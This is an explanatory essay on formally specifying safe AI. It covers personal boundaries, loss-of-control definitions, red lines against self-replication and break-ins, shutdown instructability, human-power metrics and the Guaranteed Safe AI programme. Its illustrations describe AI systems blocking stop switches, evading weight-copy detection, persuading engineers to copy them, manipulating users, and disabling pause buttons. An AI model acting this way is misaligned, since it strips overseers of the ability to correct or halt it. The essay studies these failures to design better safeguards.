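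An unconscious accident victim is a harder case, because she can't decide anything. Most people would want the surgeon to operate. If the rule forbids operating, then not all good values imply Q, and the first arrow in Dalrymple's chain fails. If the rule allows surgery she would have wanted, it depends on her preferences, which boundaries were supposed to let us avoid specifying.

**Persuasion.** A lie enters through the ears like any other sentence, so it doesn't count as infiltration. Dalrymple called this a weak point of the concept. He suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all, and having other AI systems reject any action that amounts to a message. Another commenter replied that this was probably not an option, given how companies and governments already use AI. Dalrymple also suggested a formal test for deception, but that requires a model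 of what people believe, and he admitted that such models aren't entirely accurate.

**Pollution.** A later comment in the thread gives the example of a billion AI systems that each release a trace of toxic gas. Critch's measure understates the combined harm if each system is scored separately, because mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of an effect. Suppose someone has a 10 percent chance of falling ill, and a factory that runs half the time raises it to 20 percent when it runs. The infiltration is about 0.014 bits. If 1,000 machines that each raise the chance by 0.01 percentage points replace the factory, they cause the same amount of illness, but their separate infiltration scores add up to only about 0.00002 bits, roughly 700 times less. As with the delivery robots' scratches, the specification has to score all the machines together.

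**Food.** An AI system could starve a town by buying up all the food at a fair price. Every farmer agrees to the sale, and nothing enters anybody's body. Extending boundaries to include property doesn't help, because, as one commenter noted, most people's food belongs to a farmer until they buy it. Dalrymple's answer was to add a few constructive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. These fit the same form:

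f(τ) = min(0, food available to the worst-off person − food she needs)

This repair is sensible, and a system can still fully meet the revised score, but someone had to think of food to propose it.

### Can a finite list secure survival?

A commenter on Lakin's compilation doubted that any finite set of such rules could ensure survival. In the commenter's example, an AI system automates the whole economy and waits until people have forgotten how to run it. Then it stops maintaining the machines, and everyone dies even though the system never crossed a boundary.

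Lakin replied that if the system had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This argument works only if somebody obtained the promise. Dalrymple's constructive goals deal with the case more directly, since the food score falls as soon as people go hungry.

The difficulty is knowing that the list is complete, not that it is finite. A finite rule can cover endless cases, as the 80-decibel limit covers every possible piece of music. Another commenter predicted that any definition of a boundary would either allow some easily described way to torture or destroy a person, or forbid so much ordinary contact that it was useless. This is a conjecture, and a reply pointed out that nobody had shown it for every definition. But the repairs for food, consent and persuasion all came after somebody described a case, and a capable AI system might find cases that no commenter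 has.

Kolly and Segerie describe a partial remedy in which language models would help people write the rules and would search for extreme situations where every rule holds but people are still unhappy. This validation by counterexample can reveal only the gaps that the models find.

### Duties that lead to extinction

D’Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI system can follow respectable moral duties and still be a danger to humanity. Deontology is the family of moral theories based on duties and permissions, and many of its defenders think that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting. From this he derives an alarming conclusion:

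1. Creating a person causes both the pains and the pleasures of that person's life.
2. Causing pain is a harm, and causing pleasure is a benefit.
3. Harming is permissible only if the benefits are dramatically greater.
4. In an ordinary life they aren't.
5. So it is wrong to create people.

An AI system that accepted this might simply refuse to help, or shut itself down. But it might expect people to use it to settle the galaxy, which would involve it in creating an enormous number of new people. Some versions of deontology also require agents to prevent their own future wrongdoing. The system might then calculate that killing or disabling about 10¹⁰ people today is better than helping to create 10²³ later.

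Few people who believe in moral duties would accept that, and D'Alessandro doesn't claim they must. He worries that an AI system may lack the common sense that makes a human philosopher reject the theory at this point. He concludes that developers should put safety before morality when the two conflict and a catastrophe is possible.

Dalrymple's proposal largely follows that advice. It limits what a system may do without relying on a theory of which lives are worth creating, and it forbids killing or forcibly sterilising anyone. But D'Alessandro also denies that adding absolute prohibitions makes a moral theory safe. A ban on all risk forbids almost everything, as it did for the tea robot. Any permitted level of risk is arbitrary and gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. For example, a system that must choose between a thousand deaths and extinction should choose the thousand deaths,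 even if both options exceed the limit.

Graded scores help with the last problem, because −1,000 is better than −8,000,000,000. But they don't determine how close to zero is acceptable, or how to combine different people's scores. In 2022 Dalrymple described a "night watchman" AI that would judge the world by the score of its worst-treated citizen. This prevents the system from sacrificing one person for the comfort of the rest. But if one citizen is already at −10, everyone else can fall to −10 without changing the overall score.

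A world without people also has no boundary violations, so it scores zero, just as the tea robot's speed rule is satisfied in an empty corridor. The system couldn't kill people to bring about that world, because killing violates boundaries, but it could persuade them to stop having children, and the concept is weakest on persuasion. The list would need another feature, such as a population that doesn't collapse.

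It also matters whose violations count. In Dalrymple's 2022 post, only the effects of the system's own actions would count toward the scores for an initial period, while it builds its infrastructure. After that, a murder by a human would lower the scores too, so the system would have to act as a police force, and stopping a murderer usually means crossing his boundary.

### Formal rules, judgement and law

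A commenter on the 2022 post asked why anyone should want a formal statement. The commenter argued that people can't reliably evaluate even a few hundred lines of formal text, so they would have to judge informally whether to trust it, and could instead apply that judgement directly to the AI system's plans.

Dalrymple replied that human judgement is buggy and inconsistent, since people disagree with one another and the same person may judge two equivalent situations differently. He said that judging plans is even harder. He compared formal prohibitions to laws, which specify with increasing precision the things that are definitely bad. He credits laws with much of the historical reduction in bad things.

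The comparison supports part of his case. A speed limit is crude, but it treats drivers alike, people can debate it before anyone is hurt, and nobody has to assess each journey from scratch. A boundary rule would have the same advantages.

Laws don't work by their wording alone, though. As with "reasonable" driving, courts fill in the gaps later, and legislators close loopholes after somebody has used them. A formal rule has no judge to notice that buying up all the food defeats its purpose. Another participant in the discussion added that any system able to find a plan that provably satisfies the rule will also tend to exploit the rule's weaknesses. Companies do this with tax law, but governments can amend it the following year. A rule meant to prevent extinction would have to be much better than most laws from the start, because nobody could amend it after it failed.

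### After 2023

In 2023 Lakin described boundaries as a booming subtopic of AI safety, and a workshop on them followed that winter. The idea then became less central, and in March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his 2022 post saying that the plan for his new ARIA research programme had largely replaced it. Work on related questions continued, and as late as December 2025 a post on automatically discovering agents linked to *Formalizing «Boundaries»*.

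None of these posts gives a boundary rule that a verifier could apply to a real person. One later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's article complained that the technical work on Dalrymple's wider plan had mostly focused on mathematical foundations. He wanted small prototypes instead, though he expected them to fail. He also asked whether the plan was meant to cover an AI system controlling a household robot doing chores and, if so, how it would allow this.

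## Loss of human control

An AI system can respect everyone's boundaries and still be impossible to stop. A rule against this requires a definition of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of AI risks by a large group of experts, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. It defines loss of control as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

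This definition is harder to check than `G ¬scald` because it depends on what people *could* do. If nobody ever tries to stop a system, its log will be the same whether or not it would have stopped. The word "anyone's" also excludes a stolen system that obeys the thief, since that system is still under somebody's control.

The Report separates active from passive loss of control. In active loss, the system undermines control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss, people hand important decisions to the system and stop overseeing them, either because they trust it or because the decisions are too fast or complicated to follow. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), concentrates on active loss and on cases where regaining control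 would be "extremely costly or impossible".

Suppose an AI system draws up a hospital's staff rota. If it changes the password managers use to overrule it, that is active loss of control, and a monitor could watch for the change. Passive loss occurs if the managers keep the password but no longer know how to make a rota, and there may be no single event for a monitor to detect.

Delegating to AI does not by itself make the loss of human control permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people may still have real decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to regain control.

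Researchers don't agree on a definition of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no usable definition in the literature on AI, defence, aviation or nuclear safety. It instead proposes three degrees, which it calls deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. An erratic system with a working off switch could be out of control by that standard, though probably not by the 2025 Report's.

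### Red lines

Policymakers can avoid some of this dispute by setting red lines, which forbid particular acts that would make a loss of control more likely.

In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought Western and Chinese scientists together in Beijing. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is autonomous replication or improvement. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) quotes two others, under which no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", or to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it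 might cross the other red lines.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight co-authors discuss nine possible red lines, including self-replication, breaking into computer systems and physical attacks on people. These are "behavioural" red lines, which a system must not cross even if a user asks it to. Russell and his co-authors want each line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but admit that some of the nine do not meet these criteria. For example, whether an answer amounts to advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knows.

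The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which its organisers presented at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 but doesn't name any. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* lists examples from the campaign, including a ban on self-replication without explicit human authorisation and a requirement that people can shut a system down immediately if they lose control of it. According to Fast Company (2025), developers would have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross the lines.

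Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, doubt that anyone can formally separate right from wrong behaviour without listing every case, and compare the problem to loopholes in the law. A red line is easier to write because it only has to describe one kind of act, but even self-replication and break-ins, which look like two of the clearest examples, are hard to define.

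### No self-replication without permission

As a formula, the rule is short:

`G (copies_itself → permitted)`

The simplest test for whether a system has copied itself is to check if a new file contains exactly the same weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. A system could defeat this test by rounding each weight slightly. Allowing a small difference between the files would catch that, but not a new model trained to imitate the old one, which may share none of its weights. A test that compares the models' answers might catch the imitation, but it might also flag a competitor's product that happens to give similar answers.

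A specification that forbids an agent from copying itself has to define "itself". Many agents consist of a model on a company's servers plus instructions, stored notes and tools. Such an agent could copy the notes and instructions, pay for another account with the same company, and start a second agent without moving any weights. The 2026 Report describes a laboratory study in which a model copied weights and code to new servers after being led to treat them as its own. If the files had belonged to a different model, this wouldn't strictly be self-replication, but it would be just as worrying.

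**Create.** Data centres start new copies of popular models all day as demand rises, so the rule has to identify who or what caused each copy. That is easy if the agent writes the file itself. But experts at a December 2025 meeting warned that an AI system could persuade people to do things it can't do itself (The Future Society, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, 2026). If an agent persuaded an engineer to copy it, the log would show that the engineer made the copy.

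**Permission.** A checkable version could require a signed approval that names the file *x* and the destination machine *m*:

`G (copy(x, m) → approved(x, m))`

A program can check the signature, names and date on an approval, but not whether the engineer understood what she was signing, whether the agent had misled her, or whether she had the authority to approve it. It can also be unclear what a general order permits, such as whether a manager who tells an agent to keep a website running whatever happens has permitted the agent to put a spare copy of itself on another server.

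A conservative rule can limit how much data a system sends out, which avoids having to define which transfers are permitted. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the system can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, moving them all takes about 1,000 days. A monitor can enforce the limit without knowing what the files contain. But the limit wouldn't delay the transfer of a small model for long, and it would hinder any agent whose job involves sending large files.

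### No breaking into other computers

Russell and his co-authors describe a break-in as unauthorised access to a computer system. One might hope to define "unauthorised" technically, as getting past a security check, but the two can come apart:

| How the agent gets in | The owner agreed | The owner did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| The computer accepts its password | Ordinary login | Login with a stolen password |
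| It exploits a security flaw | Security test that the owner ordered | Break-in |

A good log can often show which row a case belongs to. The column depends on what the owner agreed to, which may be recorded in a contract, in an email, or not at all.

Ownership can also be unclear. A shop may rent a server from a cloud company and keep its customers' data there, and a security test could need permission from both. The shop may have agreed to a test of only one server, or for only one week. Rules for deployed agents therefore have to define the agents' authorised scope.

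The IDAIS red line on cyberattacks covers only attacks that cause serious losses. That makes it easier for governments to agree on but harder for a monitor to apply, since the size of the loss may not be clear until months after the attack.

Here too, a conservative rule is easier to check:

`G (connects(m) → m ∈ L)`

A rule that the agent may connect only to machines on an approved list works well for an agent that needs three known servers, as long as those servers don't give it a way to reach others. An assistant that does errands online needs to contact new machines every day, so somebody has to keep deciding which ones to add to the list.

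These two lines are still fairly good candidates for specifications, because most of their difficulties arise in unusual cases, and developers can set strict limits where an agent's task allows. But a system could obey both lines and still ignore an order to stop.

### A strategy for stopping the system

A more general rule would require that, at every moment, the humans have a strategy that brings the system to a stop. The temporal logic used for the tea robot can't express this, because it describes what happens, not what someone is able to make happen. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed a logic for such abilities, called alternating-time temporal logic. In their notation, the humans' ability is:

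`⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ F stopped`

A strategy is a rule that chooses the humans' next move from everything that has happened so far. The formula is true in a given state if some strategy leads to a stop whatever the system and everyone else do. The full requirement is that this holds in every state the system can reach:

`G ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ F stopped`

Suppose a care robot has a stop switch on the wall. While the robot is working, pressing the switch always stops it. But if nobody presses the switch, the robot can move in front of it and stay there.

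| State | A stop is possible | The humans can force a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking the switch | Yes, if the robot moves away | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Yes |

At the start, the humans can force a stop by pressing the switch immediately. The requirement still fails, because the robot can reach a state in which they can no longer force a stop. The requirement needs the words "at every moment" to rule out this case.

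A verifier can check the rule that humans can always stop the robot by working backwards from the set of states in which it has stopped. The verifier adds every state in which the humans have a move that leads into this set whatever the robot does, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. If the robot can reach any state outside the final set, the rule fails. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the model, but a model of the open world would be enormous.

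The notation also clarifies the IDAIS lines, which concern what a system is *able* to do. A ban on the ability to break in could be:

`¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ F break_in`

This specification requires that the AI system have no strategy that guarantees a break-in. A monitor can't confirm from a log that the requirement is met, since a system may have an ability it never uses. Read literally, the requirement also permits a system whose attacks succeed nine times out of ten, so a better version would limit the probability that an attack succeeds.

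### How the stop rule can hold while control is lost

The stop rule can hold trivially. A robot with no off switch satisfies it if its battery always runs out after eight hours, because the robot stops whatever the humans do. The formula also treats "the humans" as one perfectly coordinated team, so a valid strategy for stopping the robot could require a nurse, an electrician and the manufacturer to act in the same second.

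**The humans may be misinformed.** Suppose a robot has two switches, and a nurse can press only one at a time. One stops the robot and the other does nothing, but the robot can secretly swap them between presses. In every state, the humans can win by pressing the working switch, but the nurse can't tell which switch works and might pick the wrong one every time. The logic still counts this as a winning strategy because, in its basic form, it allows strategies to depend on facts that the players can't see.

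Stricter versions require people to make the same move in situations they cannot tell apart. The nurse then has no strategy, so the rule fails, as it should. But checking becomes much harder, and no algorithm can decide every case if team members see different things and remember what they have seen.

A strategy the nurse could use helps only if she sees a reason to use it. If her screen wrongly shows that all is well, she won't use the switch, even though it works.

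**The stop may come too late.** `F` means "eventually", so a stop next year would do. The rule could instead set a deadline of ten seconds, but a software agent can send thousands of messages in that time, while a lift may need longer to reach the next floor safely. A better rule is that the humans can stop the system before it does any harm:

`⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ (¬harm U stopped)`

`U` means "until", and the system must still eventually stop. This version needs a definition of harm, which requires choices about utilities and defaults.

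**Stopping may cost too much.** Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid and nobody else still knows how to. The switch works and everyone knows where it is, but pressing it would cut the power to every hospital. The stop rule holds, although the humans have lost control passively. One repair is to limit the cost:

`⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ F (stopped ∧ cost ≤ c)`

This fits the 2026 Report's wording. Regaining control is extremely costly if humans can force a stop only at a very high cost, and impossible if they can't force one at any cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework for responding to incidents on this difference. Someone still has to choose c, and the cost of a blackout is at least partly a matter of opinion.

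### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a definition that addresses all three problems. Its example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The chatbot first decides how to steer the conversation. The user may then ask it to shut down, and if so, the chatbot decides whether to comply.

In their notation, H = 0 means that the user asks for a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system and any agents it has created have shut down. U measures how good the outcome is for the user, with zero as a neutral level. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

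- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the user asks for a shutdown, it certainly happens. The "do" means that the model imposes the request, so the condition also covers situations in which this user would never ask.
- **Vigilance:** whenever E[U | what the user sees] < E[U if shut down | what the user sees], H = 0. If letting the system continue is worse on average than a shutdown, given what the user can see, she asks for a shutdown. The system has to make sure that she does.
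- **Caution:** E[U if shut down] ≥ 0. On average, a shutdown doesn't leave the user below the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that such a system leaves the user no worse than neutral on average. She asks for a shutdown, and gets it, whenever that would be better than letting the system continue. The expected result is therefore at least as good as a shutdown, which has an expected value of at least zero (neutral) under the caution condition.

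The definition also separates control from good results. Suppose talking to a chatbot is worth 1 to the half of users who enjoy it and −1 to the other half, who would be better off without it. An honest chatbot that obeys requests gives an average of 0.5, because the unhappy users leave and get 0. Another chatbot gets exactly the same results by working out what each user wants, manipulating her into asking for the opposite, and then doing the opposite of what she asks.

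Suppose the users change their minds and care only about being obeyed. The honest chatbot still serves them well, but the manipulative one fails every time. Carey and Everitt use this kind of test to define "non-obstruction", which requires that users do at least as well with the system as they would if it were shut down, even after their values change. Carey and Everitt prove that a system passes this test for every change that leaves users as vigilant as before if and only if it meets the first two conditions.

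The third condition deals with the electricity grid. An AI system that has made itself indispensable isn't cautious, because shutting it down would leave people badly off. A system that does its damage before anyone can stop it will usually fail the condition too, because the damage counts even if people then shut the system down.

The three conditions only partly solve the problem of misinformation. Suppose a system does good worth 1 on nine days out of ten and harm worth −5 on the tenth, a shutdown is worth 0, and the user's screen looks the same every day. The average is 0.4, so a vigilant user can let the system run. The system meets all three conditions, although she would have stopped it on the tenth day if it had shown her what was happening. Carey and Everitt write that a system that meets the conditions can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their formula rules this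 out only when shutdown is better on average given the information she has.

They acknowledge several other limits. A system that cures cancer could pass while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because the benefit outweighs the manipulation. Whether a system passes also depends on its user, so one that is safe with an alert nurse might fail with a tired one. Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the user's true values. If a developer could write those values down, a system could pursue them directly, and the user would have much less need to correct it.

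Obedience can be defined without referring to values, which makes it the best candidate for a formal check, but the definition must specify what counts as shutdown. Cutting the power to a grid controller could be dangerous, and switching off an agent achieves little if it has already handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt suggest that a system should ideally stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user", but "responsibly" is as hard to formalise as "reasonable" is in traffic law.

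### Measuring human power

Shutdown is only one of the things people may want to be able to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many different goals a person could achieve:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if she tried. The sum covers all the goals she might have, and the result is in bits. The exponent can be any number above 1 and is 2 in the experiment. This measure resembles the side-effect measures based on reachable states and auxiliary goals, but it concerns what the human, rather than the agent, can do.

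Suppose a care home resident can reliably reach any of eight places. Her power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a robot locks her in the bathroom, she has one place left, and her power falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes unreliable options count for less, so a garden she can reach only half the time adds 0.25 to the sum instead of the 1 that a reliable place adds.

V also depends on what she knows and on the mistakes she is likely to make. An open door adds little to her power if nobody has told her it is open. The model assumes that people prepare for the worst the robot could do without breaking a promise, so a labelled button gives her more power than an unlabelled one that does the same thing.

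In a small simulated world, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase the power of a person stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The measure serves as an objective, but a specification could instead require a minimum value of it for each person, `G (W ≥ θ)`. The objective already has a similar effect, because it minimizes the sum of 1/Σ V(g)² over everyone. If someone's last two options become one, her contribution to the sum rises from 0.5 to 1. Another person who already has at least two options contributes at most 0.5, so nothing that person gains can fully offset that increase. People with many options get less protection. The objective allows someone with a hundred options to lose one if another person with a hundred gains two.

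The measure of human power doesn't guarantee that people can stop the system. If "the system has stopped" is one of 1,000 goals that a person can reliably achieve, losing it lowers her measured power by only log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot might disable its own pause button if it calculates that doing so greatly increases human power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham think it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when total human power increases. For a specification meant to prevent loss of control, a disabled pause button is a failure, so the measure would need a separate stop rule.

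The evidence for Heitzig and Potham's approach is also thin. They call for independent attempts to break it and for tests with real people. They warn that the robot's model of human behaviour could be inaccurate in convenient ways. For example, if the model overestimated how well people cope, the robot would overestimate their power too.

The measure can also miss passive loss, because V includes the robot's help. Suppose the resident can reach eight places as long as the robot pushes her wheelchair, but only one without it. Her power is 3 bits, although she depends on the robot completely. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start to act at random, or even against people. A verifier could go further and calculate her power with the robot switched off:

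`G (W_without_robot ≥ θ)`

An AI system running the electricity grid would violate this rule once nobody else could run the grid, even if the system had done nothing wrong. But a robot would also violate it if a resident could reach only one place before the robot arrived, even though the robot didn't cause that. A fairer rule would compare the power she would have if the robot were taken away with the power she would have if she had never had one. This baseline becomes harder to estimate the longer she relies on the robot.

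## Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

A verifier can use definitions of harm and control only if it also has a world model to apply them to. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building AI systems around a specification, a world model and a verifier, an approach they called Guaranteed Safe AI. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Joseph Halpern, whose definition of harm the paper offers as a starting point. Dalrymple also launched a related programme at the British funding agency ARIA. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding.

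In the paper's formal definition, a specification is a function ψ(π, m) that takes a policy π (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model m, and returns a number from 0 to 1. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system passes if the number falls in a permitted range. For the tea robot, ψ could be the probability that nobody gets scalded in an hour, with a permitted range of 0.9999 to 1.

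This definition doesn't restrict what ψ measures. Even a function that returns 1 for every robot counts as a specification, so telling good specifications from bad ones requires another criterion.

### Eight levels of specification

The paper ranks specifications from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each kind would provide if somebody managed to build it. For the tea robot, the levels might look like this:

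| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer trains the robot and sells it |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions | A panel watches recordings and votes on whether the robot seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | "Don't upset the residents" |
| 3 | Handwritten formulas for limited properties | `G ¬scald` |
| 4 | A logical formula with learned predicates | `G ¬distressed`, where a neural network recognises distress |
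| 5 | A formula that AI writes in parts and people audit | Thousands of small definitions of household accidents |
| 6 | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive properties | A full definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in every context | Nobody has one |

A prover cannot use specifications at levels 1 and 2, because the standard exists only in the judges' heads or inside the AI system that interprets the sentence. Engineers who design controllers routinely work at level 3.

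Level 5 suits tasks with too many details for a person to specify. An AI system could write 3,000 definitions covering hot soup, loose rugs and mixed-up pills, and people would check each one. At ten minutes per definition, checking them all would take a nurse 500 hours, and she could still miss a gap between two definitions that are each correct. AI systems already write good specifications for short programs, so auditing specifications is probably now a bigger obstacle than writing them.

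The paper's scale mixes how much a specification covers with who wrote it. It puts level 6 above level 5, although an AI-written formula could cover just as much as a handwritten one. A higher level isn't always better, since a correct rule against scalds protects people more than a comprehensive definition of harm with a serious mistake in it.

### Formulas with learned predicates

Level 4 is for concepts that people can recognise but can't define, such as distress. People can label thousands of recordings of residents as distressed or calm, and a neural network can learn from the labels. A person writes the logical formula `G ¬distressed`, but the predicate `distressed` gets its meaning from the data. It is true of a state *x* if the network's score N(*x*) is at least 0.5.

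This improves on asking an AI system to interpret a whole sentence. Anyone can see that the formula forbids distress at every moment, not just on average. The developer can test the network separately, on recordings it hasn't seen, and replace it without changing the rest.

A proof about such a formula shows only that, in the world model, the robot never reaches a state that the network scores at 0.5 or more. Residents could still be distressed in states that score lower. If the network learned to recognise distress mainly from crying, a robot that frightens people into silence could satisfy the formula.

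Even if the network does well on tests, the robot may still choose bad plans often. Suppose the robot has 10,000 possible plans for the morning, and 100 of them would distress somebody. The network catches 98 of those and raises no false alarms, so it approves 9,902 plans, two of which are bad. If the robot picks an approved plan at random, it picks a bad one about once in 5,000 mornings. But if the two bad plans are also the fastest, perhaps because they involve rushing a resident who is too polite to complain, a robot that always picks the fastest approved plan will pick a bad one every morning. The proof holds in both cases, and the second is another example of Goodhart's law.

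Engineers can prove some things about the network itself, such as robustness to small changes:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x′) and N(x) are on the same side of 0.5

This rules out cases where an invisible change to an image flips the network's answer. But a network that wrongly classifies *x* as calm also has this property, as long as it makes the same mistake about every nearby input.

The world model must also supply the network's inputs. If the network takes video, the world model must be able to generate realistic faces, which makes it much harder to audit than a model of cups and corridors.

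Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data can't uniquely identify a person's reward function, even in unlimited amounts. If a resident drinks every cup of tea a robot brings her, she may like tea or she may hate to refuse, and watching her drink another thousand cups won't show which is true.

### ARIA's specification language

People need a language to write such formulas in, and ARIA set out to develop one. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, aimed to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world.

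He planned a "gatekeeper" workflow in which AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change. Other AI systems would train a controller and search for a proof that it met the specification. A small, formally verified program would then check the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody would have to trust the AI system that found it.

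The language deliberately contains no list of the things that exist in the world, because Dalrymple thought people couldn't write one in advance. He wanted a common framework in which experts on power grids, epidemics or robots could define their own terms and connect their models. The language would therefore let someone define `Harmed` but wouldn't supply the definition.

Part of the language is close to the probabilistic temporal logic used for the tea robot. A typical statement is that if A is true at one time, the probability that B is true at a later time lies between two limits:

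l ≤ P(B at t₁ | A at t₀) ≤ u

If A is "a resident is in the corridor when the robot sets off" and B is "she is unhurt when it arrives", the lower limit *l* might be 0.9999.

The language also has to handle uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Suppose an engineer doesn't know how often visitors step into the robot's path. If she treats the possibilities as equally likely, the result depends on how she lists them. If she lists "steps out" and "stays put", each gets a probability of one half. If she divides "stays put" into "sits" and "stands still", the probability of stepping out falls to one third.

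Dalrymple therefore wanted world models that contain sets of probability distributions. A specification has to hold for every distribution in the set. Suppose a visitor steps out on a fraction *p* of trips, and this leads to a scald 0.4 percent of the time. The risk per trip is 0.004*p*. With a limit of 0.0001, the results are:

| Assumption about *p* | Highest risk per trip | Result |
|---|---|---|
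| Exactly 0.01 | 0.00004 | Passes |
| Between 0.001 and 0.02 | 0.00008 | Passes |
| At most 0.05 | 0.0002 | Fails |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.004 | Fails |

With a range, the engineer doesn't have to invent an exact number or assume that every visitor does the worst possible thing. She still has to justify the ends of the range, because nobody can prove that visitors step out on at most 2 percent of trips.

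In a revised thesis later the same year, Dalrymple added operations for finding the worst case and for calculating regret, the gap between what a system achieved and the best it could have achieved. Regret is useful because it includes the benefits a system missed. A pure worst-case rule tends to favour doing nothing, since almost any action turns out badly in some possible world.

### A limit on harm, compared with doing nothing

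The thesis gives one complete example of a specification, which limits the probability that an AI controller harms somebody:

E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω))
 ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω determines everything uncertain, such as who walks down the corridor and when. The world model runs twice with the same ω, once with the AI controller controlling the system S and once with a controller that does nothing. The statement in the large brackets is true if some person *v* is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The expected value E of a true-or-false statement is the probability that it is true, so the formula requires this probability to be below 1 in 10,000.

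Using the same ω for both runs reveals harm that overall rates hide, as with the risky treatment. If a resident usually falls on 1 percent of days, and the robot prevents all those falls but trips her on an equal number of other days, her overall fall rate doesn't change. But the probability that the robot causes a fall is 1 percent, a hundred times the limit.

Doing nothing can be as bad a default here as it was for side effects. One of the programme's proposed applications was balancing an electricity grid. If a controller that does nothing would cause a blackout, this default allows the AI controller to harm anyone the blackout would have harmed.

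`Harmed` is also either true or false, so someone who would have bruised her knee anyway counts as harmed in both runs, even if the AI system kills her in one of them.

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", so one victim counts the same as a whole town. An AI system with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing all 20,000 people in a town meets the limit, although the expected number of deaths is one. Limiting the expected number of deaths to 0.0001 would rule this system out. Dalrymple offers the formula only as an illustration, and these faults are fairly easy to fix once noticed.

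### What a DNA synthesiser could prove

A DNA synthesiser helps illustrate the dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI. The machine builds DNA from a sequence the user enters, so a malicious user could try to make part of a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues propose two very different specifications for the synthesiser.

One appears among the paper's "low-hanging fruit", as synthesisers "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". If L is a list of forbidden sequences, the rule is:

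`G (makes(s) → s ∉ L)`

Software can compare every order with the list, and a verifier can prove, without using any biology, that the software never passes a listed sequence to the hardware.

The paper's longer example is much more ambitious. It asks for the rejection of any sequence that somebody could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health:

`G (makes(s) → ¬harmful(s))`

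This formula is just as short, but nobody can define `harmful`. Whether a new virus makes people ill depends on their cells, their immune systems and their earlier infections. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois ran one of the most advanced simulations of a cell, which covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple one. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can take years to develop. The paper concedes in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics alone.

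Critics of the ambitious version argued that a proof would require simulating whole human bodies. Supporters replied that this criticism was unfair because checking a list requires no such simulation. The paper contains both proposals, so both sides have a valid point.

The list is useful, but it leaves out a lot. A slightly altered version of a listed sequence may be just as dangerous, and the list can't include undiscovered viruses. A conservative rule could reject everything similar to a listed sequence, but it would also block vaccine research. A level 4 specification could use a network that has learned to recognise dangerous sequences. This would probably catch more than the list does, but the proof would show only that the machine never makes anything the network flags.

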